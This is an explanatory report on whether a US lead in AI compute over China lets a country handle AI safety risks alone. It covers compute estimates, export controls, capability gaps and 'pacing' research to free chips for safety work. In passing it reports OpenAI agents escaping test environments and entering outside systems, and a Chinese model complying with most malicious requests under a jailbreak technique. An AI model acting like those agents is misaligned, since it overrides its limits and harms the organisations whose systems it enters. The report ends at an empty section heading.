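# Whether a lead in computing power lets a country address AI safety risks on its own

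## What is a compute lead, and what would it take to handle AI safety alone?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. "Compute" usually refers to the chips, the buildings and the power together. A country has a compute lead over another when it has more compute for AI, and the lead is normally given as a ratio. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, puts the United States' lead over China at about nine to one. AI safety covers accidents, deliberate misuse and, in the extreme case, loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse.

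People who take these risks seriously disagree about what a compute lead is good for. One side makes what can be called the slack argument, that a country far ahead in compute can slow work at the frontier and put spare chips into safety without falling behind. The frontier here means the most capable models in existence and the work of building their successors. Parrack calls the slowing "pacing" and defines it as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an earlier essay on superintelligence from Situational Awareness, similarly argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because rivals in a tight race feel forced to drop their caution.

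The other side argues that faster progress at the frontier produces accidents, misuse and imitators in many countries at once, each with its own laws and regulators, and that no leading country has authority over them all. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), one reason researchers give for preferring treaties to domestic regulation is that no jurisdiction can contain AI-related harm within its borders. ITIF, a Washington think tank, holds that some AI risks are too big for either the United States or China to manage alone, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) claims that no country can manage any global challenge alone.

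The argument is nearly always about the United States and China. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues for tighter limits on chip sales to China. The paper says China is the only other country with well-funded, talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. But the same question would apply to China if it were ahead, and it applies to any company with far more chips than its competitors.

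### Compute and its uses

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people. Compute has three main uses.

Training and research is the use of compute that gets the most attention. In training, a developer runs data through a model repeatedly and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of the spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6 per cent going to final runs. The estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on things like experiments,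 synthetic data and unreleased models. A lead could therefore be shorter if followers learn what worked and skip many of the experiments, as they can in theory. It is unclear whether they do. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu caution that data from three companies, with wide error bars, cannot settle the question.

Compute also goes to serving users, which engineers call inference. Every answer a model gives uses compute, so with more chips, more copies of the model can run and serve more people. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving its roughly one billion users. In 2024, research had the larger share.

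Safety work is the remaining use of compute. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings, train them to refuse harmful requests and monitor them once they are running. Much of this work needs chips that could be used for something else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the knowledge from safety research, which can benefit everyone, with the compute it requires, which is scarce and which its owner can keep others from using. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the cost of the testing and disclosure in recent American safety bills at only about 1 per cent of training costs, based on the author's own arithmetic and conversations with people in the laboratories. That estimate does not include the cost of deliberately slowing research.

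Compute is also the easiest input for a government to control, because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy an algorithm or a model file. Sastry and colleagues list four related properties. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, for example, was 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI equates with the needs of about 1.5 million American homes. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse a buyer. They are also quantifiable, so officials can measure, report and check how much computing power someone has. Finally, a handful of firms dominate key steps of production, such as chip design and the manufacture of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

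The control still has gaps. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made about 3 million chip dies for China's Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of American restrictions. RAND estimates that together they match the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Renting chips also gets around the control, because American law covers their sale but not remote access to them. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models could be dangerous yet need very little compute, a limit that better enforcement would not remove.

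### Three kinds of lead

A country can have a large lead in compute but only a small lead in capability or use. A capability lead is how far ahead a country's models are, most naturally measured by how many months ago the leader had models as good as the follower's best models now. A lead in use is how much more widely a country's firms, government and armed forces put AI to work. Much of the public argument about who is "winning" switches between these kinds of lead without distinguishing them.

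A country can have far more compute than a rival without its models being far ahead. In a spring 2025 commentary, RAND forecast that China would probably match American models within the year, even though the United States had roughly ten times the compute. It compared a country short of chips to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still turn out one flagship product but cannot make many products or sell them everywhere. Such a country can concentrate its chips on a few important models, but it cannot support many frontier companies, many simultaneous training runs or a very large number of users. In an estimate it calls uncertain, Anthropic put the best American systems at least several months ahead in May 2026, so the forecast of parity seems to have been premature.

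CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, expects a compute lead to bring a growing lead in capability if technical trends hold and export controls become more effective. It argues that the country with the most compute can train the most advanced systems and also run the experiments that lead to the next ones.

The sources disagree more sharply about use. RAND treats AI systems as virtual employees whose number depends on an economy's chips, so a tenfold lead in compute means roughly ten times as many of them. Astral Codex Ten, which also separates compute, models and applications, thinks China is most likely to lead in applications, because it is better at advanced manufacturing and its government can override objections about jobs or intellectual property. Anthropic divides use into adoption at home and distribution abroad, and warns that a country with slightly weaker models could gain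 more from them by integrating them faster. The safest reading is probably that compute limits how much a country can use AI, and other factors determine how close it gets to that limit.

The United States' compute lead can be larger than that of any one American project, because no single project controls all the chips in the country. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute between them. When Parrack compares one leading American lab with a Chinese counterpart, the ratio drops from nine to about three and a half.

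### Four tasks

"Addressing AI safety" is too vague a phrase to test either argument against. It covers at least four tasks:

1. Making one's own models safe, so that they do what their developers intend and resist misuse.
2. Keeping other countries' models from causing a disaster. Anthropic cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 per cent.
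3. Stopping the misuse of capabilities that have already spread. The hard case is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters. Anyone can then run it, alter it and strip out its safeguards.
4. Responding to accidents abroad. In the summer of 2026, as Parrack recounts, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their test environments, took over a German software wiki and entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia.

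A country might be able to do one of these alone and be helpless at another.

### Who has to act

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment does not use it up, as with clean air. Countries benefit from a global public good whether or not they contribute to it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Governments solve this problem within their own countries through taxes and regulations, but there is no such authority between countries, as Scott Barrett points out in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Any international arrangement therefore has to give its members reasons of their own to keep to it.

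How serious the problem is depends on how many countries have to contribute. The Richmond Fed traces this idea to the economist Jack Hirshleifer in the early 1980s. Barrett's 2007 book *Why cooperate?* applies it to states and distinguishes three cases.

Some goods need only a single best effort. For example, one country can build a satellite navigation system that people everywhere can use. Other goods depend on the sum of efforts. Each country's cuts in greenhouse gases help a little, but the effect on the climate depends on the total. The remaining goods depend on the weakest link. Smallpox vaccination had to succeed everywhere. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, smallpox would still be around if health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate his contacts.

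The slack argument mostly holds for goods that depend on a single best effort. Barrett's chapter for the Task Force makes the more general point that public goods are easier to supply when countries are unequal. But a country that can act alone may not do so. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, notes that leaders who could pay for such a good would still rather that someone else did.

One of the four safety tasks, making one's own models safe, looks like a best-effort task. The leader needs nobody's permission to do it, and Blomquist and colleagues put fundamental advances in this category, such as methods for proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. But a safety method differs from satellite navigation because it protects people only from the models whose developers apply it, and applying it may take time or reduce performance. The leader may also hesitate to share it.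 Blomquist and colleagues give the example of better tools for seeing how a model reasons, which could improve oversight but also help someone build riskier applications. So although discovering a safety method is a best-effort task, the protection it gives the world depends on who adopts it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from an international meeting of scientists, argues that even competitors gain from sharing certain kinds of safety work, including risk evaluations and ways of verifying what others are doing.

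Keeping other countries' models from causing a disaster is the clearest weakest-link task, since unsafe development anywhere could put everyone at risk. It differs from eradicating smallpox in a way that helps the leader. Smallpox could survive in any poor village, but a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips, which few countries have. A leader that controls the supply of chips therefore has some leverage over each of those countries. Much of the dispute is about how strong that leverage is and whether it extends to smaller models that need few chips.

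Misuse of capabilities that have spread falls into two categories. Preventing the spread is a weakest-link task, because one open-weight release is enough to spread a capability and nobody can recall it. Defending against misuse is closer to a best-effort task. Anthropic reports that Firefox, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025. Those fixes help the browser's users anywhere in the world, but only if they install the update, which is a small-scale version of the adoption problem.

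Handling accidents abroad comes closest to a sum of efforts, because the developer has to disclose what happened, the victims have to find and repair the damage, and the victims' own authorities have to investigate. According to Parrack, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A leading country can reduce such accidents by making its own models safer, but it cannot repair the damage in another country's hospitals or ministries. Countries can easily copy one another's procedures. Blomquist and colleagues point out that experienced people to carry them out are harder to find.

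Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that, across these categories, a great power may have enough resources, and enough at stake, to pay for a public good whatever others do. It might treat AI safety this way while pursuing its own interests. But they warn that rivals may see its unilateral decisions as moves in a race and speed up, which would undo some of the safety it paid for.

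## How large is the American compute lead, and how much time is it worth?

Estimates of the American compute lead over China range from about five to one to about sixteen to one. Parrack's October 2026 estimate of nine to one falls near the middle. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people count. Analysts can assign a chip to the country where it is located, the country whose companies own it, or the country whose companies use it. The highest estimate covers only leading laboratories.

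### Counting the chips

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. They divide the operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. For example, Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts it at around 20 million in May.

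The lowest ratio, about five to one, comes from MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart in a bank's newsletter. It shows the United States with about 75 per cent of frontier AI compute, China with 15 per cent and the European Union with under 5 per cent. MUFG credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The chart is probably based on, or closely related to, a Federal Reserve (2026) note from the same month, which uses Epoch's data on AI computing clusters. Those data stop at July 2025 and include only verified Chinese systems, so the Fed's staff treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and the true ratio could have been lower.

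Newer data suggest the opposite. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of China's domestic production to work out where the world's chips had gone. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one.

But this measure counts chips by location, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that rented capacity made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. If so, China's share rises from 10 to about 12.5 per cent, and the American lead falls to just under six to one. American companies also use data centres abroad, which would push the ratio back up. The rental share is uncertain, since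 ChinaTalk put it at more than a third in April, before it rebuilt its model.

Counting chips by owner leaves different gaps in the data. Epoch AI's ownership data exclude smuggled chips and, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's total.

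The size of the lead also depends on the unit used to measure it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data, measured in gigawatts, and puts China's share at around 11 per cent. Measuring in power probably overstates China's share, because Chinese-made chips do less computing per unit of electricity.

Most of this evidence fits a national ratio of between six and ten to one. A ratio of nine to one is plausible but near the top of that range.

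### Production, purchases and the export rules

All these figures describe the chips countries have accumulated, but the gap in new production is much wider. In May 2026 Anthropic cited an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This compares one year's output at two companies, so it does not mean the United States has 25 or 50 times as much compute as China.

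Epoch AI reached a similar result for 2026 by estimating how many chips each company could make. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million and Nvidia 5.9 million, with each Huawei chip having roughly a seventh of the computing power on paper. Huawei's output would then equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or 6 per cent at the edges of Epoch's confidence intervals. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, with 384 in one system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But its software is less mature, so its real performance is probably worse than its performance on paper.

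Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips* says that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch thinks that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

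Nvidia is also only part of the American supply. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

China has more computing power than its own chip production would provide because it gets so many chips from the United States and its allies. Astral Codex Ten quotes projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington allowed sales of better American chips, it would add only about twice as much. The 11-fold lead that Anthropic cites assumes that the United States tightens its restrictions. The size of the lead therefore seems to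 depend at least as much on policy as on industrial capacity.

US rules bar American companies from selling Nvidia's A100, H100 or newer Blackwell chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (September 2026). Officials license sales of the weaker H20 and the stronger H200 case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff on the H200. Beijing discourages its companies from buying American chips, to help Huawei, but made official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours.

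On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that closes much of the loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, and existing providers have ninety days to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there.

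The rule could deprive China of a lot of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but it doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. There are early signs of an effect. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

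### How far ahead the models are

American models are months ahead of Chinese ones, but the gap has always been smaller than the compute ratio might suggest. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

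Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says there is evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, and it adds two months to the lead for this reason, based on its author's personal estimate.

Another commonly quoted gap, four months, is between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged by this much on average since January 2026. The lag equals 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This comparison overlaps with the one between American and Chinese models because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but it would count American open-weight models among the followers and exclude private Chinese models from that group.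 The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks.

The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that it could reach nine months if tighter controls and defences against copying hold Chinese laboratories back. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, the best public American model had 65 points and the best Chinese model had 47. A recent change to the index's method had widened that difference slightly.

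### Why such a large ratio gives such a short lead

One reason is that the country's chips are divided among companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they use it for their own products and cloud customers as well as for frontier models. This is why Parrack's ratio between single laboratories is much lower, at about 3.5.

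IFP's estimate is far higher. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even after counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives 16 as the ratio between the two countries, which seems to be a looser use of the same figure. IFP and Parrack may be grouping laboratories differently, but the difference between 3.5 and 16 is too large to ignore. The ratio between laboratories is less settled than the national one, and it matters more for the race to build better models.

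Laboratories also use much of their compute to serve users (about half of OpenAI's in 2025), so a country can run many more chips without doing proportionately more research. But the leading companies are expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with its compute spending growing fourfold a year.

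Returns to compute also diminish. Twice as many chips allow twice as many experiments, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87). If research speed generally rose with the square root of compute, doubling a laboratory's compute would speed up its research by about 41 per cent, and a ninefold advantage in a single project would triple the project's research speed.

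Compute still matters at the frontier despite diminishing returns. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, separating the effect of training compute from the effects of a model's release date and developer. Greater training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance differences among frontier models. Behind the frontier, better techniques, some proprietary and some shared, greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Advancing the frontier therefore takes a lot of compute, much more than matching earlier frontier models.

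Followers also benefit directly from the leader's work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how innovations spread when researchers gossip, change employers or reconstruct them from public information. Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others may put more effort into reproducing it. Chinese companies use distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. According to ChinaTalk, followers can also buy specialised training data and practice environments for less a few months after the leaders did.

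China's other strengths seem to explain less. Qian examines electricity, talent and data in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace missing chips. It has many talented researchers, yet of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American ones in 2025. Its large stores of raw data matter less because more of the work now happens in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text. Post-training needs specialised data, which Chinese laboratories still buy. Qian cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026.

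### Turning a ratio into months

Converting a compute ratio into time requires the yearly growth rate of effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year on both sides, a follower with 1/R of the leader's compute is log R ÷ log g years behind, so the same ratio is worth less time when growth is faster.

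The older rule of thumb, from Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, was that ten times the compute was worth one to two years. This implies growth of between about 3.2-fold and 10-fold a year. IFP calculates that its 16-fold compute ratio should produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies growth of about 13-fold a year.

Other values of g are possible. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, but using that number alone for g assumes that methods do not improve. At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the smallest amount of training compute known to be enough to reach a given capability level halved about every two months. This rate combines results for several capability levels, and it depends on how much weight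 each level gets, which the author chose subjectively.

The table applies each rate to the three ratios:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead at 3.5 to 1 | Lead at 9 to 1 | Lead at 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, chips only (Epoch AI) | 16 months | 29 months | 36 months |
| 3.2-fold, slow end of the older rule (Astral Codex Ten) | 13 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| 10-fold, fast end of the older rule (Astral Codex Ten) | 7 months | 11 months | 14 months |
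| 13-fold, implied by IFP (ChinaTalk) | 6 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 60-fold, rapid catch-up (MIRI) | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

Parrack describes the compute lead as "multiyear" even though American and Chinese models are only months apart. At the growth rate of chip sales, China would need more than two years to build the compute the United States has now. It needs much less time to match today's American models, because the compute needed to match them keeps falling.

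More than one explanation fits the measured gap of about seven months. IFP starts from a 13-month lead and estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5. 80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is consistent, since a fourfold ratio is worth half as much time as a 16-fold one. But IFP had little evidence for its estimate of distillation's effect, mainly experiments such as those DeepSeek reported for its R1 model. If Parrack's compute ratio of 3.5 is more accurate, IFP's own growth rate gives a lead of six months without any distillation. Stopping distillation could roughly double the American lead on IFP's account, but would do much less if Parrack's ratio is right.

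Parrack and Astral Codex Ten disagree partly because they start from different compute comparisons and use them to estimate different things. Astral Codex Ten treats the national ratio as the difference in size between the best models each country can train. It also assumes that China copies American methods and smuggles chips, and would otherwise expect a gap of four or five years. Its estimate of one to two years is still longer than the gap Epoch has measured, probably because no American company can put the whole country's compute into one model. Parrack compares a single pair of laboratories and calculates research speed, assuming that both have equally capable models to help them.

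A leader working at 1.9 times the follower's speed does in a little over six months what takes the follower a year, so its lead should grow by nearly six months every year. Chinese models have instead stayed between four and fourteen months behind since 2023. Copying may have offset most of the speed advantage, or the advantage may be smaller than 1.9. The advantage may also be recent, since Parrack expects compute to matter more for research speed as AI systems do more of the research.

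The estimated effect of the November rule on rented chips depends heavily on how compute is converted into time. The title of ChinaTalk's article puts the rule's effect at six months. If China lost a third of its frontier-usable compute and could not replace it, the American advantage in that compute would grow by half. At the growth rate of chip sales, that is worth about five months, close to ChinaTalk's figure. At the rate implied by IFP, it would put Chinese models only about two months further behind.

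## How could a country spend a compute lead on safety?

Parrack makes the fullest case for using the lead for safety. He accepts the safety reasons for slowing down and asks only whether the United States is in a position to do so. He argues that because more compute speeds up research, a leader can match its rival's research with some of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. Even if the research advantage turned out not to exist, the leader could still run far more AI systems than its rival. He concludes that pacing "looks affordable".

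### Moving chips from research to safety

Suppose an American laboratory has 3.5 units of compute and a Chinese one has 1, which is Parrack's ratio. Suppose also that their models are equally capable and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If both spend all their compute on research, the American laboratory works about 1.9 times as fast. It needs only 1 unit to match the Chinese laboratory's speed, so it could move the other 2.5 units, or 71 per cent of its compute, to safety and security.

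Parrack also suggests a more cautious split, in which the leader spends twice as much compute on research as the rival does. The leader's research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, and its lead would grow by about three and a half months a year. The table shows these options, along with two in which Chinese companies combine their chips.

| What the American laboratory does | Units for research | Units left for safety and security | Research speed relative to the rival |
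|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 3.5 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Spends twice what the rival spends | 2 | 1.5 (43%) | 1.4 |
| Matches the rival | 1 | 2.5 (71%) | 1 |
| Matches two pooled Chinese laboratories | 2 | 1.5 (43%) | 1 |
| Matches a Chinese pool of 3.5 units | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |

Matching the rival would also give the laboratory nearly two years to make progress that would otherwise take one, and its safety researchers would have more chips throughout. The extra chips probably have diminishing returns in safety work too. Under the square-root rule, a laboratory that increased its safety compute 26-fold, from 0.1 units to 2.6, would do that research only about five times as fast.

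The compute available for safety is smaller in practice, because laboratories also have to serve their users. If both laboratories spend half their compute on serving users, the American one has 1.75 units left for research and needs 0.5 to keep up with the other. That leaves 1.25 units for safety, or 36 per cent of its total compute.

The example also leaves out copying. The 80,000 Hours podcast compares distillation to a fourfold increase in chips, which would turn the rival's 1 unit into 4, more than the American laboratory has. But a follower can only copy what the leader has already done, so the benefit shrinks as it catches up. A leader that only matched its rival's compute would therefore probably lose some of its lead but keep the rest. ChinaTalk similarly expects limits on American research compute to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

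### What if China pools its chips, gets more of them or pulls ahead?

Parrack considers three objections. China might pool its compute when the United States cannot, export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling is the most serious of these for a single laboratory. If America has nine times as much compute as China, an American laboratory with less than a ninth of its country's chips could not match a fully pooled China, even if it spent no compute on safety. The leading laboratories seem to be close to this threshold. The five developers with the most compute have, on average, less than a tenth of the world's total each, and China has roughly a tenth.

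China is unlikely to pool all its compute, though, because its chips are of different makes, sit in different companies' data centres and are partly busy with customers. The United States could also respond by pooling its own. With a nine-to-one lead, a single American project would need only 11 per cent of the country's compute to match a Chinese project that used all of China's. But American laboratories are private competitors, and Beijing can probably order companies to combine their efforts more easily than Washington can.

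If export controls failed and the Chinese laboratory's compute doubled to 2 units, the compute the American laboratory could spare for safety would fall from 2.5 units to 1.5. Pacing is easier to reverse than most ways of using a lead, because the leader still owns the chips and can move them back to research. But the leader would have to notice the change in time, which may be difficult because the low and high estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China differ more than fivefold.

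The leader could lose its lead by accident if it misjudged how far behind the follower was. Suppose China got three months ahead. If the American laboratory put all 3.5 units back on research, it would need about three and a half months to catch up. That calculation assumes that both sides' AI systems help their researchers equally. This is least likely to be true if AI systems do most of the research, because the country with the better systems would then also have the better researchers, and a small lead could become hard to reverse.

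### More defenders than attackers

Parrack's fallback does not depend on research speed. If American and Chinese models stayed roughly equal, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several defenders against every Chinese attacker. He regards nine as a rough minimum. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for every 0.5 in China, or 17 times as much.

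The ratio of 17 is based on the United States as a whole matching Chinese research only once. If five American laboratories each matched it separately, the ratio would be 13, which is still a very large advantage. The exact ratio matters less than whether a numerical advantage is enough for a successful defence. In cybersecurity, an attacker may need only one flaw, while the defender has to find and repair many. The owners of vulnerable systems also have to give defenders access and install their fixes.

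Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects more generally to treating an AI lead as if it were military power. He thinks military power depends on specific differences in what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch an attack that the victim's systems cannot detect or counter. If none of them can detect an attack, nine defenders are no better than one. Having more defenders probably helps most with work they can divide up, like searching old software for bugs, and less with recognising a new kind of attack.

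### The price of testing and disclosure

Some safety measures cost so little that the size of the lead hardly matters. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the best-known estimate of their cost in November 2025, based on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These mainly require large developers to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

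Alexander estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training GPT-6. People in the laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would add much more to the cost than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 per cent overall. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and checks on the location of chips, which he expected to be demanded next. After spending this 2 per cent, a country that could have trained a model 10 times as big as its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as big.

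Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so the change from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. He also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Together the rules would double the cost of training and halve the ratio to five, a loss of about four to seven months. That is a large part of the lead Epoch AI has measured, so the conclusion depends on the rules adding little to the cost of training. He reasonably concludes that anyone worried about the race should worry first about chip exports, which could reduce the United States' lead far more.

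The estimate includes the delay that testing and disclosure would cause, but not a long pause. A developer that stops research for six months loses six months of work, however little it spends on testing, and money cannot fully make up for that. Alexander says that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, which would let the United States keep its lead if China complied. His figures therefore show that the United States could keep its lead under the rules of 2025, but they don't show whether it could do so under the slowdown proposed in 2026.

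A country might be able to hold finished models back for longer testing without losing its lead. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American laboratories keep building at full speed but delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would wait six months longer for new models to learn from. If copying saves them about six months, the real gap between the countries might stay the same or even widen. The American laboratories would lose some revenue, though probably not all of it to Chinese competitors, according to ChinaTalk.

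Release delays protect the public only from released models. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. ChinaTalk also does not count such delays as pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratory keep growing as fast as before.

### Security and fewer setbacks

A lead has little value if a rival can steal it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying models, stealing weights (the parameters that make up a trained model) or learning research secrets. He cites RAND's 2024 finding that frontier laboratories were not on track to protect themselves against a state, and argues that pacing would give them time to improve their security. Improving security takes engineers and secure buildings more than AI chips, so the compute lead helps mainly by letting laboratories take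 that time without falling behind.

Some defences are already reducing distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and try to detect people who are collecting it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. At OpenAI, the success rate of testers hired to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences. In coding, a model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden, so Chinese laboratories can still train on those actions.

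Security is also where safety and competition conflict least. Alexander points out that making a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI also makes it harder for Chinese spies to hack into. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Location tags on chips, which safety advocates want for monitoring a future pause, would also make smuggling easier to catch. For these reasons, he thinks it is too early to know whether safety rules would slow the United States down or speed it up relative to China.

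Parrack makes a similar argument about setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, so a laboratory that avoided these by working more steadily might lose no time overall. Suppose a laboratory working at full speed loses two months a year to setbacks. A steadier laboratory that avoided them all could work at 83 per cent of full speed and make the same progress over the year. Under the square-root rule, it would need only 69 per cent of its research compute to do so, leaving 31 per cent for safety.

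This is the most attractive of the mechanisms because it requires no sacrifice, but the evidence for it is thin and comes mainly from one company in one year. Nobody knows how many of OpenAI's setbacks a slower pace would have prevented. The benefit depends on using the extra time to fix the laboratory's methods, because a laboratory that kept the same methods might have the same accidents a little later.

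### Amodei's proposal

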